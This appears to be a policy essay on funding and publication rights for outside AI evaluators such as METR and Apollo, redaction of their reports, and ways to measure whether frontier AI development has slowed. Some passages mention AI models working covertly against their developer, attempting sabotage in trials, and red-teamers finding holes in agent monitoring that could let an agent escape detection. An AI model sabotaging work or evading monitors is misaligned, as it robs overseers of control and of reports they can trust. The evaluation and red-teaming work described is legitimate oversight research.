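A levy would make developers pay without letting them choose which organization gets the money. A 0.1% levy on a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year would raise $65 million every year, close to METR's $71 million in commitments, which may be spread over several years. If employing one evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, $65 million would pay for 130, more than twice METR's full-time staff. Matching the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest would require a rate of about 0.3%.

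Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the sums are small. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A levy could pay for higher salaries and training, but new evaluators would take years to gain experience.

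Revenue is also an imperfect basis for a levy. A developer with a powerful unreleased model and few customers would pay almost nothing, although its model might need the most scrutiny. Basing the levy on computing power as well would deal with this.

The levy would have to be compulsory. If three developers contributed equally to a voluntary pool, any of them could threaten to withdraw a third of its budget. Even a compulsory charge can fail if the payers can choose who receives it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the office's fee income in the years before the bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

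Insurers have an incentive to assess risks accurately because they lose money if they underestimate them. Companies that insure steam boilers have inspected them since the 19th century for this reason. But suppose a developer has a policy that pays at most $1 billion, and a $20 million evaluation would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The evaluation would save society as a whole an expected $500 million a year but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurance is therefore better suited to funding checks for frequent, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that pacing is mainly meant to prevent.

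### Donors and governments have interests too

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's policy of refusing money from AI companies and their executives doesn't fully address this concern, because it doesn't cover the companies' investors. A donor who owned shares in Anthropic might welcome a mild report on Anthropic and a harsh one on OpenAI.

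Donors who fear AI could create the opposite bias, because reassuring results might make their cause look less urgent. In that case p would be negative, and the evaluator would gain from exaggerating the danger. METR has twice agreed this year that the risk from Anthropic's existing models was low, which is some evidence that it doesn't write to please such donors. Governments have mixed motives too, since an administration that wants its country's companies to win a race may not want to fund evidence that they should slow down.

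No source of money is neutral, but they aren't all equally bad. A developer loses sales directly if a finding delays its model, while most donors and taxpayers don't. An evaluator with ten equal donors also loses only a tenth of its income if one withdraws, and multi-year grants protect it further. Publishing donors' names and their holdings in AI companies would let readers judge the remaining bias. If three evaluators, one funded by a levy, one by donors and one by a government, examined the same developer and agreed, their agreement would be more convincing because their funders want different things.

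None of this prevents a developer from rewarding evaluators personally with a job. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical US professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Even an evaluator paid entirely from taxes could soften a report in the hope of joining the company later. A waiting period before evaluators may work for a developer they have assessed would reduce that temptation, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit unless their pay rose to compensate.

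## What evaluators may publish

The contract that gives an evaluator access to a developer's secrets usually also limits what it can reveal, so even an honest, skilled and well-funded evaluator can end up publishing very little. METR's earliest work was an extreme case, because it tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives this as one reason METR did not want people to say it had "audited" those models.

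Developers now promise much more. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Either phrase could cover five separate rights:

1. to state conclusions, such as that a developer has crossed its threshold
2. to show the evidence for them
3. to disclose that the developer removed something
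4. to explain how the removal affects the conclusions
5. to choose when to publish

A developer can grant some of these rights and refuse others. An evaluator that may only state conclusions can announce that a model is dangerous, but readers have to take its word for it. If it can't disclose that material was removed from a report, readers may think the report is complete. If it can't control when it publishes, an accurate report may come out after the developer has replaced the model.

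### The October negotiations

According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators over publication rights said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another, and one of the people said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have softened.

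Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

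OpenAI's answer and the sources' account can both be true, because a company can leave every conclusion unchanged and still decide how much of the evidence readers see. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to examine is confidential.

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October in "our approach to working with AI companies", which it describes as its current principles. According to Reuters, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that METR's embedded team could publish assessments without the company's approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can still require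 limited redactions. These redactions cover much the same areas that are off limits to the team, including certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly explain the nature of the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still need the company's permission to publish. That could mislead the public even if every report it approves is honest. Suppose six of ten reviews are favourable, and Anthropic blocks two of the four critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. Anthropic might never refuse a report, and SecureBio did publish a pilot review while in this tier, but outsiders would not know about a refusal. A public register that listed every review before work began would reveal the missing ones. Since 2007,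 US law has required public registration of many clinical trials, partly because drug companies had left unfavourable trials unpublished.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was done under older and much looser terms. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's explanation in German. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was removed.

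METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The summary below also draws on accounts by thezvi, 80,000 Hours and ETV Bharat.

| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed or limited |
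|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | An estimated rate, and benchmark scores that include three unreleased models | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | A best guess | Most of the reasoning behind it |
| Possible bottlenecks | That METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months, but was not confident | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |
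| Data that METR examined | A summary list | The detailed description |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public version still includes informal staff polls about productivity, which METR considered very weak evidence. A reader who saw only what METR could publish might therefore underrate its case.

METR acknowledged that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Full publication might not have settled the matter, but this uncertainty makes removing the evidence more harmful. A trustworthy summary can nearly replace evidence that points only one way, but when the evidence is ambiguous, outsiders need the original to have a chance of spotting an interpretation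 that both organisations missed.

METR used its right to explain how missing information affected a conclusion. After reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, it announced that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers could not see the private version, but they learned in which direction to correct the public one, which they could not have learned from a mere notice that information was missing.

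Even a fuller notice can confuse people. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung* said that Anthropic had revised the content of METR's report and risk assessment. But METR had kept control of its conclusions, and removing evidence is different from rewriting them. A notice should therefore first state who wrote the conclusions and whether the developer could change them.

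A developer can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood Research, the other nonprofit in the Hugging Face investigation, changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to its conclusions. But they acknowledged that not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and edited it. A right to publish can't remove that pressure while developers can choose whether to invite evaluators. Evaluators could at least publish the developer's comments with their own replies, as some scientific journals do with referees' reports.

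### The terms for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI

Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models work covertly against the company. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even of evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports that Apollo's conclusions will be independent but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them.

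The ban on removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable is welcome but hard to enforce, because most embarrassing facts about unreleased models are also confidential. A consistency test would help. If OpenAI allows Apollo to publish that a model attempted sabotage in 0% of trials, it should not be able to call the rate confidential when it is 12%. Apollo and OpenAI could agree, before either knows the results, which figures to publish.

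Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a formal statement is harder to disown later than an informal remark. But it also lets the company suppress true testimony when there is no written record. Disclosing a refusal might also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the incident. A fairer rule would let Apollo publish an unattested claim, labelled as such, if two employees had confirmed it separately and OpenAI had had a chance to reply.

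According to thezvi, Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if Transluce found a serious gap in the alignment tests for OpenAI's most capable model, it might be unable to tell the public.

### Anthropic's case for the redactions

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who answered METR's report, accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons, which ETV Bharat quotes in full: the information was commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

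The safety argument can be set out like this:

1. The removed evidence shows what is making Anthropic's research faster.
2. Rivals could use it to speed up their own.
3. They do not already know it.
4. Faster rivals would make AI development more dangerous.
5. A smaller removal would not have prevented this.
6. So Anthropic was right to remove the evidence.

Some of the evidence would be much more useful to rivals than the rest. METR's list of what it saw, as thezvi quotes it, includes past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the training compute used in each area of work, and which staff were credited with progress. A rival could look for gains where Anthropic had found them, copy how it divided its compute, and offer jobs to those staff. The list also includes counts of lines of code, which would be of little use to a rival.

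It is harder to tell what rivals don't already know. They can learn from the public version that AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, that it mainly assists human researchers, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. OpenAI is also trying to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The leading developers therefore probably know the general approach, though not which parts work best at Anthropic. Developers further behind would have more to learn, so publication might help them most.

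METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and might be well placed to judge whether one already knows the other's secrets, but its safeguards prevent it from freely comparing what it learns at the two companies. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These safeguards are a good response to the fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals.

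The argument is weakest on whether removing less would have been enough. For example, a hypothetical chart might show that Anthropic now needs a quarter as much compute as a year ago for one kind of training and two thirds as much for another. Naming the two kinds would show rivals where to look for savings, but labeling them A and B would hide that and still let readers check METR's arithmetic. Other passages might be publishable with rounded figures or ranges, or with only the older data. These methods wouldn't always work. METR warned that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing something sensitive.

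Anthropic has also shown that it can release sensitive facts selectively. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the public version gives codenames for three unreleased models and the months their training ended. These facts reveal the company's pace but not its methods. Anthropic may have had a good reason for each removal, but a general warning about a roadmap doesn't justify removing most of the best evidence. To justify that, Anthropic would have to explain for each passage why a milder edit would fail.

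Even if every premise of the argument for secrecy is true, following it would skew the evidence the public sees. A developer could publish all its evidence that AI is not speeding up research, because that evidence wouldn't show rivals how to speed up their own. It would have to withhold evidence of a dramatic speed-up, which would help rivals most. The public would then get detailed support for reassuring findings but none for alarming ones, and might reasonably but wrongly find the reassuring ones more convincing.

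Safety and commercial interest are also both reasons for the same redactions here, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The roadmap argument applies only to readers who could use the evidence to build AI or might pass it to someone who could, so it gives Anthropic little reason to withhold the full report from a government body that can keep it confidential.

### Remedies for redaction

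The simplest remedy is to fix in advance which categories of information can be removed, and Anthropic has done this for METR's embedded work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the categories as limited and predefined. They also have to be narrow. The rule for the November assessment, "any non-public information", was fixed in advance too, but it covered almost everything. A good test is whether two lawyers who read the contract separately would predict the same removals. They might well disagree, for example, about whether "model architecture" includes a discovery about training efficiency.

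A contract could also require the developer to offer a substitute for whatever it removes. American courts have handled classified information this way since the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which lets a judge allow the government to replace a classified document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the relevant facts, if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. In an evaluator's report, the substitute would have to support the conclusion about as well as the original. A chart with anonymous labels might meet that standard, but a sentence saying only that evidence exists would not.

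A log of removals would let readers see the size and place of each gap. Lucas Sato of METR gave a small example after METR evaluated GPT-5, when he listed the redactions as details and specific language about a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. US government agencies that withhold documents in freedom-of-information lawsuits often have to produce a similar list and justify each item. An evaluator's log should also record which conclusion each removed passage supported, and whether it would make a reader more or less worried.

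Someone still has to check that the log is accurate, and a second cleared reader could do so. METR's check of Anthropic's own redactions is a partial precedent. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions that METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its February risk report. For METR's own report, the reader would have to be someone other than METR, such as a rival evaluator or a retired judge with technical advisers.

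The gain from a second opinion can be large. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has crossed a threshold. An evaluator would announce a crossing in 90% of cases where there was one and 20% of cases where there wasn't. Its announcement raises the probability of a crossing to 82%. If a second reader with the same error rates independently agrees, the probability rises to 95%. The real gain would be smaller, since two people who read the same ambiguous evidence may make the same mistake.

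Each extra reader also increases the risk of a leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the second reader work only on the developer's premises.

A government body could receive the full report. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for it. METR suggested in 2025 that developers might disclose some information only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. One model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which receives drug companies' manufacturing secrets and leaves them out of its published reviews of approved drugs.

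A technical agency would be a safer recipient than a congressional committee, because federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority can go to prison, while the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. The agency could also act on what it read if the law gave it the power. A duty to hand over everything might discourage developers from looking for risks, a drawback that METR acknowledged in 2025. Requiring certain tests would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer skip those tests to avoid having findings to report.

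These remedies help little if the developer can delay a report indefinitely. A contract might give the developer 14 days to request removals. The evaluator could then publish without the disputed passages and add them later if the dispute was resolved in its favor. METR finished its assessment of Anthropic on 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month, so a six-week review could have kept the findings from investors until after the sale.

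Some delays in publication are justified. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing details of a weakness before OpenAI had fixed it could help an agent or an attacker escape detection. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Evaluators could use a similar limit for security flaws and still announce immediately that they had found some.

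Trade secrets also go out of date, so redactions could expire. A developer might have to release a removed passage after 18 months unless it persuaded the second reader that the secret still mattered. Faster AI research would justify a shorter period, because most secrets would lose their value sooner.

### When the only proof is a trade secret

Suppose a developer must stop enlarging its training runs once AI has doubled the pace of its research. An evaluator concludes that this has happened, but its only evidence is a new training method, invented largely by AI, and the records of how much time the method saves. Any useful description of this evidence would let rivals copy the method. The developer says the evaluator has misread the records.

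METR's report was an easier case because the benchmark scores were public, and Cotra could conclude from the public text that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Here, the evaluator can publish its conclusion and disclose that all of the proof has been left out, but if another organisation disputes the conclusion, the public can't check which of them is right.

If a threshold counted as crossed only once the evaluator had proved it publicly, a developer could escape any threshold by crossing it with a secret method. If the evaluator's word were enough, a mistaken or hostile evaluator could halt a company that couldn't defend itself without revealing its best idea. An adjudicator separate from both could avoid these problems by reading the proof in private, so that the threshold could bind without anyone publishing the evidence.

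The developer might refuse to show the method even to the adjudicator. Under US law on state secrets, if the government won't let a defendant use classified evidence that the court considers necessary, the judge can dismiss the charge or decide the disputed point against the government. A developer could likewise keep its secret, but the finding against it would stand and it would have to stop enlarging its runs. The adjudicator could publish its full reasons once the method was old.

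Rivals would still learn from the announcement that a method for doubling the pace of research exists and is worth looking for. No redaction could hide that without also hiding the conclusion.

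## What it means for development to have slowed

Even an evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish has to decide what it means to say that AI development has slowed. The *pace* of development over a period is the change in a capability measure divided by the time the change took:

pace = (C(t₂) − C(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁),

where C(t) is again the score of the best model in existence at time t. If the best score on an index such as the ECI rises from 150 to 165 in a year, the pace is 15 points a year.

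Someone who says that development has slowed may be making any of four claims:

1. It is slower than before. The pace is lower than in some earlier period.
2. It is slower than it would have been. The pace is lower than the counterfactual pace.
3. It is slower relative to safety work. Capabilities are pulling away from safeguards less quickly, or safeguards are catching up.
4. It is later. The best model reaches a given level after the date on which it would otherwise have done so.

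The second claim can be expressed as a slowdown S:

S = 1 − (observed pace / counterfactual pace).

S is 0 if the framework has no effect and 1 if it stops progress completely. It is negative if the framework somehow makes development faster. The fourth claim can be expressed as the time gained at a level L:

T(L) = date L is reached with the framework − date L is reached without it.

Only the first claim can be checked from records of capability alone. Checking the second and fourth also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the framework, and checking the third requires a measure of safety.

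People who agree about pacing may still have different claims in mind. Some may mean that a framework makes AI development advance more slowly than it otherwise would. AI Futures Project instead defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the index has been rising by 15 points a year. Without a framework, AI's help with research would raise the pace to 28.5, but a framework holds it at 15. These figures are illustrative, but their ratio of 1.9 is METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

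Progress is no slower than in the past, but it is 47% slower than it would have been without the framework (15 points a year instead of 28.5). A gain of 30 points takes 2 years instead of about 1.05, which gains about 11 months. A critic who says that companies are advancing as fast as ever and a supporter who says that the framework has cut the pace almost in half could both be right, because they are using different baselines.

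The last two results depend heavily on the counterfactual pace. If it were 1.5 times the old pace, the low end of METR's confidence interval, the slowdown would be 33% and the time gained would be 8 months. If it were 2.8 times the old pace, the high end, the slowdown would be 64% and the time gained would be 15 months.

Whether development has slowed also depends on which past period it is compared with. According to NDTV, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. If a framework now returned the company to its earlier pace, development would be slower than in the past year but no slower than in 2024. Infobae reports that METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make that period a strict standard for a slowdown.

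METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the same share applied in the example, banning AI from research altogether would remove 80% of the extra 13.5 points and leave a pace of 17.7, a slowdown of 38%. To get to 47%, the framework would have to restrict something else as well, such as training compute.

None of these numbers measures safety. Suppose researchers had a safety scale, which nobody has, on which every extra point of capability required one extra point of safety. Without the framework, safety would improve by 19 points a year, so it would have risen 20 points by the time capability had risen 30. With the framework, capability would take 11 months longer to rise that far, so safety would have risen 38 points if safety work continued at the same rate, but only 16 if the framework also slowed safety work to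 8 points a year. In the second case, models would reach the same level of capability with worse safeguards than if there had been no framework, even though the slowdown would still be 47%.

A rule that kept new models out of all research would hold back safety work as well as capabilities work, because safety researchers use AI too and need advanced models to study. Anthropic is trying to avoid this in an experiment that Amodei announced on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) reports that Anthropic will still use the model for security and safety research during that time, provided it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

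Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. That is a substantial effort, but staff counts don't measure how much safer the models become. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is closer to a result, but it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

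### Releases and internal models

Let R(t) be the score of the best model that the public can use. If R rises by 15 points a year while C rises by 28.5, the gap between R and C will widen by 13.5 points a year, and someone who looks only at released models will miss the acceleration. In the example, that observer would report a 47% slowdown when there was none.

Unreleased models have already changed the evidence about Anthropic's pace. thezvi thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are counted. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

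Releases can also hide a slowdown. Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). An observer judging by those releases would have seen no delay, because a company can keep releasing already trained models for months after it slows work on their successors.

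A developer may also deploy a model internally between training and release. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. A model that few staff can use still counts towards C, and someone could still steal it, but it does little to speed up research. An evaluator should therefore record three dates for each model: when its training ended, when staff began using it for research, and when the public got it. The evaluator should use the first date for S and T.

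### One developer stops

Suppose one developer's best model scores 150, its closest rival's scores 148, and both are improving by 15 points a year. If the leader stops, its own slowdown is 100%, but the frontier stands still for only about seven weeks, until the rival passes 150, and then rises as before. Over the first year, the frontier gains 13 points instead of 15, a slowdown of 13%, and the world reaches every later level about seven weeks late.

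If rivals carry on unchanged, a developer that stops alone can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead. If it isn't in the lead, it doesn't delay the frontier at all. But stopping may also change how fast rivals advance. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. A rival could instead speed up by hiring the staff or buying the chips that the first developer no longer needed.

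Anthropic's postponement is much milder than a stop. The company has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't ready by January, but its smaller-scale research continues. If that research makes algorithms three times as efficient each year, six weeks of it would make the same training run about 14% more effective. The delayed model would be somewhat better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November, so a six-week delay would gain less than six weeks, even at Anthropic.

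### A pause followed by a jump

A framework can also let progress build up for later instead of preventing it. AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness in its proposal for a temporary pause. If companies had to spend all their computing power on serving customers, they could not train frontier models, but they might generate training data before the pause to use afterwards. People could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

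Suppose capabilities would rise steadily by 28.5 points a year without a pause. With the pause, they stand still for a year and then rise by 30 points in a month. The slowdown is 100% over the first 12 months but about 3% over all 13.

The time gained depends just as much on the level. A level 10 points up arrives about eight months late, but one 30 points up is only about 11 days late. With the pause, society gets about 20 days between those two levels instead of more than eight months. People who wanted time to study models at the lower level before facing the higher one would have been better off without the pause.

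A report on a pacing framework should give the time gained at several capability levels, and the fastest pace over any short period as well as the average. The level at which time is gained matters even if capabilities don't jump suddenly. AI Futures Project expects that if companies had to limit capability research to a constant share of their computing power, most of the extra time would come at relatively low levels. It would prefer to have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. But it concedes that extra time early on may be worth more if companies can't yet protect their models from theft.

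### A shortage of chips

Suppose a factory fire cuts the supply of chips, and the pace falls from 15 points a year to 10. The framework in force would have allowed 15. Development is a third slower than before, and every subsequent level arrives later than expected. Yet S and T are both zero, because the fire would have had the same effect without the framework. A government that compared the pace only with the past would attribute the whole slowdown to its framework, and might not expect the pace to rise again when the factory reopened.

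A slowdown caused by a chip shortage counts as an effect of the framework if the shortage is part of the framework. Amodei's plan, for example, includes limits on chip exports to China. If those limits slowed Chinese developers, that would be an effect of the plan, but it would affect the frontier only if one of those developers would otherwise have led it.

### What Amodei's "extra year or two" would require

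Amodei's request for "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" is a claim about time gained. Testing it requires a definition of the critical level, the date the best internal model reaches it, and an estimate of when a model would have reached it without pacing. He also predicts that "progress will still seem fast", which is compatible with gaining time because progress can be much slower than it would have been without pacing and still feel fast.

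How much slowing he needs depends on how far away the critical level is. If a model would reach it in t₀ years at a steady pace without a framework, gaining T years requires a slowdown of

S = T / (T + t₀).

| Time to the critical level without a framework | Slowdown needed to gain one year | Slowdown needed to gain two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 80% |
| 12 months | 50% | 67% |
| 24 months | 33% | 50% |

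Amodei does not define the critical level in that sentence. If he means the swarm he feared could arrive within 6 to 12 months, development would have to slow by 50% to 80%. In the illustrative example, this would mean a pace of about 6 to 14 points a year, lower than the pace before AI began speeding up research.

Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would gain far less time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will appear before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, which makes the total wait 84 days. He intends this as a generous estimate, because it assumes that no progress occurs during the waits or is stored up for afterwards, and because six generations may be far too many.

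Amodei wants a law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. By Häggström's method, that would gain 360 to 540 days, which is within the range Amodei asked for. But staff and older models would keep working during each wait. The equation used earlier for the nine-month rule accounts for the older models. It gives a slowdown of about 7% for a 14-day wait and about 30% for a 90-day wait, if capability would otherwise double every four months and each doubling adds the same number of index points. The 90-day wait would then delay a level otherwise a year away by only about five months.

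The rest would have to come from other parts of Amodei's proposals, such as letting authorities block the training of a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities. Some of his critics would not accept any finite gain. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". If such a ban worked, nobody would reach the prohibited level, so T would have no upper limit.

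Amodei also wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and his condition for the extra year or two is that developers use it to advance alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for the time as better operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (understanding what happens inside models). If developers gained two years but made no progress on any of these, they would meet his demand for time without achieving its purpose.

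### What the legislators' demand would require

Bores and colleagues demand that safety progress "demonstrably" surpass the race for capability, which is a version of the third claim. A slowdown of 47% would not satisfy this demand, and it isn't strictly necessary, since safety could also overtake capability by speeding up.

The wording leaves open whether safety must improve faster than capability or actually be ahead of it. Suppose that safety starts 30 points behind what current models require on the imaginary safety scale, then improves by 19 points a year while capability improves by 15. Safety improves faster from the first day, but takes seven and a half years to close the gap. If faster improvement were enough to let the developers stop cooperating, the framework could end on the first day, with safety still 30 points behind.

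Requiring safety to be ahead is therefore the better reading. Comparing dates could make this measurable without putting safety and capability on a common scale. For each of several capability levels, an outside body would specify in advance what evidence of safety a model at that level needs. Evaluators would then record when a developer first produced that evidence and when its best internal model first reached the level. If the evidence came three months after the model at one level and one month before it at the next, safety would have gone from three months behind to one month ahead.

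According to NDTV Profit, Amodei has suggested a similar approach with checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance further or be deployed. Dates don't remove the need for judgment, because someone still has to decide what evidence is enough at each level. If the developers decided that themselves, they could make safety appear to be ahead by requiring very little evidence.

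## Measuring pace from model capabilities

Nearly every claim about the pace of AI relies on scoring each model and fitting a line through the scores. The two most cited scores are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Both combine hundreds of test results into one number, and how they do so affects how a change of pace appears in the scores.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

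No single benchmark covers the whole history of language models. A test hard enough for this year's models would have given those of 2022 almost nothing, and a test suited to 2022 is now too easy. Epoch AI links the tests by assuming that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the expected score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

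The number *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and values of *a* together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The fit can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark only if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

Equal gains on the index produce unequal gains in the score on any one benchmark. If a is 0.1, for example, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ten more index points raise the score to 73%, the next ten to 88% and ten more to 95%.

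Equal gains on the index can differ even more in usefulness or danger. Suppose a cyberattack succeeds only if 15 steps in a row go right, and a model's benchmark score is its chance of getting each step right. A gain of about 7.5 index points takes a model from 50% to 68% on the benchmark, but its chance of completing the attack is still only 0.3%. Another 7.5 points take a model from 90% to 95%, and raise its chance of completing the attack from 21% to 46%.

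The zero and the unit of the index are also conventions. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A ratio between two paces is safer, because 30 points a year is twice 15 points a year whatever the zero and the unit. But the ratio still depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. A different curve might fit the test results about as well but space the strongest models closer together or further apart, which would change the measured acceleration.

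### How METR fits a time horizon

METR compares tasks by how long they take human experts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original 2025 study combined three sets of tasks, including 66 small pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

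METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a human the time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's results for that model: a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58, a curve so flat that a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot. If the model had solved 55% of the tasks near its horizon instead of 50%, and its odds on the other tasks had improved by the same factor, the horizon would have been about 6.8 hours, or 41% longer. With a k of 1.5, the same improvement would have lengthened it by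 only about 14%.

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and it has few that take a person more than two working days. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate from shorter ones. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was already over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. Claude Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour limit in spring 2026. For stronger models, the current tasks can't show whether the horizon is 20 hours or 200.

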